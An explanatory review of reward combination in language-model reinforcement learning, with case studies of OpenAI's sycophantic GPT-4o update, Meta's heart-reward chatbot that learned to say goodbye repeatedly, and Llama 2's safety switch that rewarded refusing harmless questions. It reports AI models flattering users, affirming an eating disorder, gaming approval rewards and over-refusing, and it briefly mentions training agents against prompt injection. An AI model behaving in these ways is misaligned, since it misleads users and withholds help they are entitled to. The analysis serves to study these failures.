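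Ichihara and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. In English-to-Japanese translation, the judge rated it above GRPO for all three models. In English-to-Chinese, it did better than GRPO with one model and worse with another. The same change ruined the output format in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, so whether to divide appears to depend on the rewards.

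### Changing only the order of normalisation

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest test of separate normalisation in *Two is better than one*. They train models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two signals from the model itself. One is agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the one being scored, plus a small bonus for format. The other is self-certainty, which measures how strongly the model favours particular next tokens. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while the range of self-certainty depends on the size of the model's vocabulary.

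Two training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model differed only in whether the reward signals were normalised before or after being added together. Normalising first gave a peak of 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 67.2% after 280 training steps. Adding first gave a peak of 69.4%, which fell to 46.5%.

The researchers also measured how strongly each signal drove the updates. When they added the signals before normalising, self-certainty's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as agreement's throughout training. When they normalised first, the two gradients were similar in size. According to their analysis, adding first weakens the signal with less spread by the ratio of the standard deviations. So the damage came from the difference in scale, and a fixed weight that offset the ratio might have repaired much of it, though they did not test one.

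Normalising the signals separately did not keep training stable for long in the same small model, whose score reached 73.2% and then collapsed to 1.1% by step 340. The full method also penalises changes to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the model becoming too certain, and it still scored 64.9% at step 340. Models trained on either signal alone ended at 0%. The one trained on self-certainty repeated a confident opening about working step by step and never gave an answer. A three-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty was much more stable, scoring 80.4%.

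### Captions that became too short

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, bring the lost distinction and separate normalisation to rewards that vary continuously. They train models to describe images, with three rewards between 0 and 1:

- Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- Recall is the share of the statements in a reference caption that the new caption covers.
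- Linguistic quality is the average of scores for clarity, fluency and coherence.

They prove that GRPO's advantage depends on an answer's rewards only through their sum. GRPO therefore can't distinguish a caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for recall from one with the scores reversed. Normalising each reward separately usually distinguishes these two, but within any one group the result is still a weighted sum, with each reward divided by its standard deviation. This creates ties between other pairs of captions, as it did with the four answers.

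The linguistic reward counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. A caption that is too short can score well on precision because it makes few claims, and one that is too long can raise recall by listing everything. The results below are for a three-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions directly.

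| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No length condition | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Upper limit only, three times the reference | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| Between half and three times the reference | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |

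Adding the rewards first left the model worse than before training on all three measures. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the lost distinctions. Differences in scale are just as plausible a cause, because rewards with the same nominal range can have very different spreads in practice. The captions were almost as short as those from a model trained without a lower limit on length, which suggests that the loss of the linguistic reward no longer kept captions from becoming too short. Measuring each reward's share of the updates, as Joarder and colleagues did, would help settle the question.

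The CapArena figures are somewhat uncertain, since another comparison in the paper lists −19.0 instead of −12.0 for what appears to be the same full method. The fall to −71.8 is far larger than this 7-point difference.

### Changing the weights during training

A fixed weight may also suit only one stage of training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that some goals reach their limit early but still receive their full share of the training effort. They propose moving that effort to goals that can still improve.

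One of their two methods starts from weights chosen by a person. After each step it checks whether the model has extended the Pareto front, as measured by hypervolume. It then multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume)

The factor lies between 0.5 and 2 and is the same for every goal, so it cannot shift effort from one goal to another. It also has no effect under GRPO as defined above, because all answers to a prompt get the same factor and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

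Lu and colleagues nevertheless report different GRPO results with and without the factor. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With most weight on accuracy, the model scored 83.2% without the factor and 85.0% with it, and its average response length was 701 tokens without the factor and 619 with it. With more weight on brevity and clarity, the average length was 650 tokens without the factor and 731 with it. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these differences are due to chance. They are about as large as the gains they report with REINFORCE, an older algorithm in which the factor changes the size of the updates.

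In their runs with fixed weights, GRPO's accuracy was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7% as the weight on accuracy fell from one half to one third to one quarter. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that weights hardly matter, but here no goal visibly suffered, so the model could probably meet all three.

The other method does change the balance between goals. It uses the gradients to estimate how much the model would improve overall from learning each goal, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In the main comparison, it produced better Pareto fronts than fixed weights did from all three starting points. The researchers intend it for cases where nobody has stated a preference. A designer who ranks correctness above brevity would not want an algorithm to give brevity more weight merely because it has more room to improve.

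### CorrGRPO and the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only the number by which GRPO divides it. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, and rewards on a large scale dominate that sum. In one of their examples, a single reward out of three supplies 91% of it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no scale:

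A = (R − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 if the reward varies within the group. In the four-answer example, correctness and format are uncorrelated, so the denominator is √2.

| Method | Right, right format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, wrong format | Separates totals of 0 and 1 from 0 and 2? |
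|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.00 | No |
| GRPO without the division | 3.50 | 2.50 | −2.50 | −3.50 | Yes |
| MO-GRPO, or GDPO before its batch step | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | Yes |
| The same, with format paid only if right | 2.37 | 0.37 | −1.37 | −1.37 | Yes, if the right answer leads |
| CorrGRPO | 2.47 | 1.77 | −1.77 | −2.47 | No |

Under CorrGRPO, correctness is still six times as influential as format. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO only multiplies GRPO's advantages for each prompt by a positive number, which changes how much that prompt counts relative to others but not the direction of its update. For the four answers in the table, CorrGRPO's advantages are more than twice as large as GRPO's. For four answers that are equally correct and differ only in format, CorrGRPO's advantages are smaller, at ±0.5 compared with ±0.87. In this example, the smaller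 reward therefore has less influence than under GRPO.

It also differs from GDPO in how it treats two simultaneous successes. When one answer wins on both rewards, the rewards are perfectly correlated, the denominator is 2, and the advantages are ±0.5. They are also ±0.5 when one answer leads on only one reward. Liu and colleagues regard this as lost information. Hu and colleagues want rewards that move together to count for less, which makes sense for some rewards. Their code experiment has separate rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing all tests. Each requires the one before, so a program that passes its tests has not achieved four independent things.

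That experiment used seven rewards in all. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO led at every model size. GDPO was level with GRPO except in the largest model. The conflict with Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO is consistently better is smaller than it looks, because in their own code experiment with three rewards, GDPO also passed about as many tests as GRPO. Its advantage there was in length and errors.

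CorrGRPO did not outperform GRPO on every reward. In the three- and seven-billion-parameter models, more of its programs passed every test, but fewer ran without errors (81.6% against 83.8%, and 80.7% against 85.5%). Passing every test had a weight of 0.60 and running without errors had a weight of 0.25, so this result may reflect the designers' priorities.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other tool outputs. The rewards for usefulness and security were both 0 or 1. On a benchmark not used in training, the seven-billion-parameter model's combined score for the two was 42.0% before training, 31.4% after training with GRPO and 47.9% after training with CorrGRPO. Because the two rewards have the same range, domination by scale can hardly explain the gain. The researchers suggest that CorrGRPO's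 models often kept more variety in their answers during training and so had more to learn from.

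## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat models are also trained for goals that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as giving replies that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward for such replies to the training of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

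The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

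Besides complimenting people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

### A new signal beside the old ones

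During training, OpenAI rates GPT-4o's replies with several reward signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and its training data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what that signal measures.

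Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15 points. The frank reply still leads by 0.25 points after any one change and by 0.1 after any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.05. Training then favours flattery, although nobody has lowered the weight on the primary signal.

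OpenAI's first, simpler explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it, which can be a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts talk to the model and tries it on a small number of users. The update generally did well on the automated tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, whereas this model harmed people by agreeing with them.

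The user trial was an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback it had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on that measure, so the trial was not an independent check.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. It maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a conflicting New York Times account, in which the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic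 and warned against releasing it. According to that account, managers approved it because users came back more often.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it kept the thumbs signal.

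### Masking, a faulty signal or another cause

OpenAI's account fits masking at the optimum, with the total reward favouring flattery even though the primary signal still favoured frank replies. But OpenAI called this account an early assessment, and it published neither the reward weights nor an ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time.

The thumbs signal may also have been faulty in itself. If it was meant to measure how well a reply serves the user, but flattery earns a thumbs-up without serving anyone, then it measures the wrong thing. Masking could still have occurred, since a faulty reward term can mask a sound one. The missing sycophancy test explains why OpenAI released the model, but not why the model learned to flatter.

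Four measurements would help to separate the causes:

| Measurement | Sign of masking | Sign of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score frank and flattering replies to the same prompts with each signal and with the total | The primary signal favours frankness, the total favours flattery | The primary signal also favours flattery, so it was not holding it in check |
| Retrain with different weights on the thumbs signal, including zero | Flattery grows with the weight | Flattery is just as common at zero, so memory, data or another change is responsible |
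| Ask users some weeks later whether the replies served them well | Cannot settle it alone | Users regret replies they had approved, so the thumbs signal is faulty |
| Run one sycophancy test on the old model, on each change and on the full update | Flattery appears only when the changes compete with the primary signal together | The old model already flatters, so part of the cause is older |

The cause may predate the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails are only indirect evidence, since they do not measure sycophancy.

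### What happened when Meta raised the weight on approval

Meta has published an experiment much like the second row of the table. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model for the company's chatbot on helpfulness, safety and a prediction of whether users would react to a reply with a heart. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight on the heart prediction. They gave each version to a separate group of users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

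| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's summary says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The gain is also small in absolute terms. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the larger weight brought about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

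The farewells came from a flaw in the signal. People often react with a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

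Across ten earlier versions of the model, the signal's average score nevertheless correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. A designer can therefore predict approval accurately and still make behaviour worse by training on that prediction. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction faces a different problem. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether users return can be much harder to model.

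Helpfulness declined gradually as the weight on hearts rose, so it was not fully masked. Each of the three scores applied to its own set of prompts, and they competed only because all three changed the same model. The weight on helpfulness never changed, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. OpenAI's primary signal could have lost influence in the same way.

Each of these training runs took one or two days on 256 high-end chips, which is expensive but within reach of a large company. Han and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 as the better balance. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, much as the length reward in the previous section counted only for correct answers.

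### Keeping user signals at a distance

Another Meta team gave user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The team tried predicting five user reactions but used only two of the predictions, for a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

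The annotators' signal could also be unreliable. For version 12, the reward model trained on real users' conversations scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons, higher than the usual 50 to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted the reward, and they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

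The live test exposed version 12 because people used that version less. The test could not be relied on to expose a fault people enjoy, as OpenAI's trial shows. The main quality measures Nie and colleagues list include preachiness, needless refusals and emojis, but not flattery. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but without a test for flattery, it is unclear how much of the rise came from it.

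### Llama 2's switch from helpfulness to safety

Designers do not have to add helpfulness and safety together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) distinguishes methods that combine the two scores directly from methods that use safety as a constraint, and it places Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, among those that use a constraint. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for each goal, with scores between 0 and 1, and switched between them:

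reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, in all other cases

The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe reply. Here are invented scores for three replies to a question about a dangerous chemical:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Switch, tagged prompt | Switch, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
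| Full dangerous instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| General, safe explanation | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Curt refusal | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

When the scores are summed, the dangerous instructions get the highest reward because they are so helpful. The switch prevents this because helpfulness cannot raise a reply's reward once its safety score is below 0.15.

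On a tagged prompt, however, safety masks helpfulness, which has no effect on the score. The curt refusal scores 0.04 points higher than the safe explanation, although the explanation is far more useful and almost as safe. The model therefore learns to refuse harmless questions that are tagged because they contain an alarming word.

On an untagged prompt, the safe explanation scores highest, but the dangerous instructions still score higher than the refusal. The switch compares the safety score of one reply with the helpfulness score of another, and the two may not be on the same scale. Above the threshold, further gains in safety don't increase the reward.

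On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, and the remaining 11% were false alarms. The threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. The other 45% would receive their full helpfulness score if the prompt had no tag.

Touvron and colleagues measured needless refusals, which were rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05%) but much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The rate rose on both sets as the researchers added safety data. They varied the amount of data but not the reward rule, so the experiment does not show how many refusals the switch itself caused.

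A switch of this kind would probably not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people, because a safety score for dangerous content would not catch a reply that calls a mediocre business plan brilliant. The switch would need a separate score for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did not yet include.

### GPT-5 and the product of helpfulness and safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced training that mainly taught the model when to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the new reward for safety-related prompts, which is

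reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a severe violation gets a safety score of 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. For the three replies above, the products are about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.02, so the safe explanation gets the highest reward whether or not anyone has tagged the prompt. Some trade-off remains, as with the drone's product reward. A fully helpful reply with a mild violation and a safety score of 0.7 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.6.

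Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one of them with a new method. On prompts with an unclear purpose, the model trained with the new method was safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall, though slightly less safe when the prompts were about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were more than one point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

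Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. So refusal training had made the model less helpful than it could have been at the same level of safety.

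The comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiplication, because the new method also taught the model to give partial answers and rewarded indirect help. The formula also has no term for user approval and applies only to safety-related prompts, so it would not reduce flattery in ordinary conversations.
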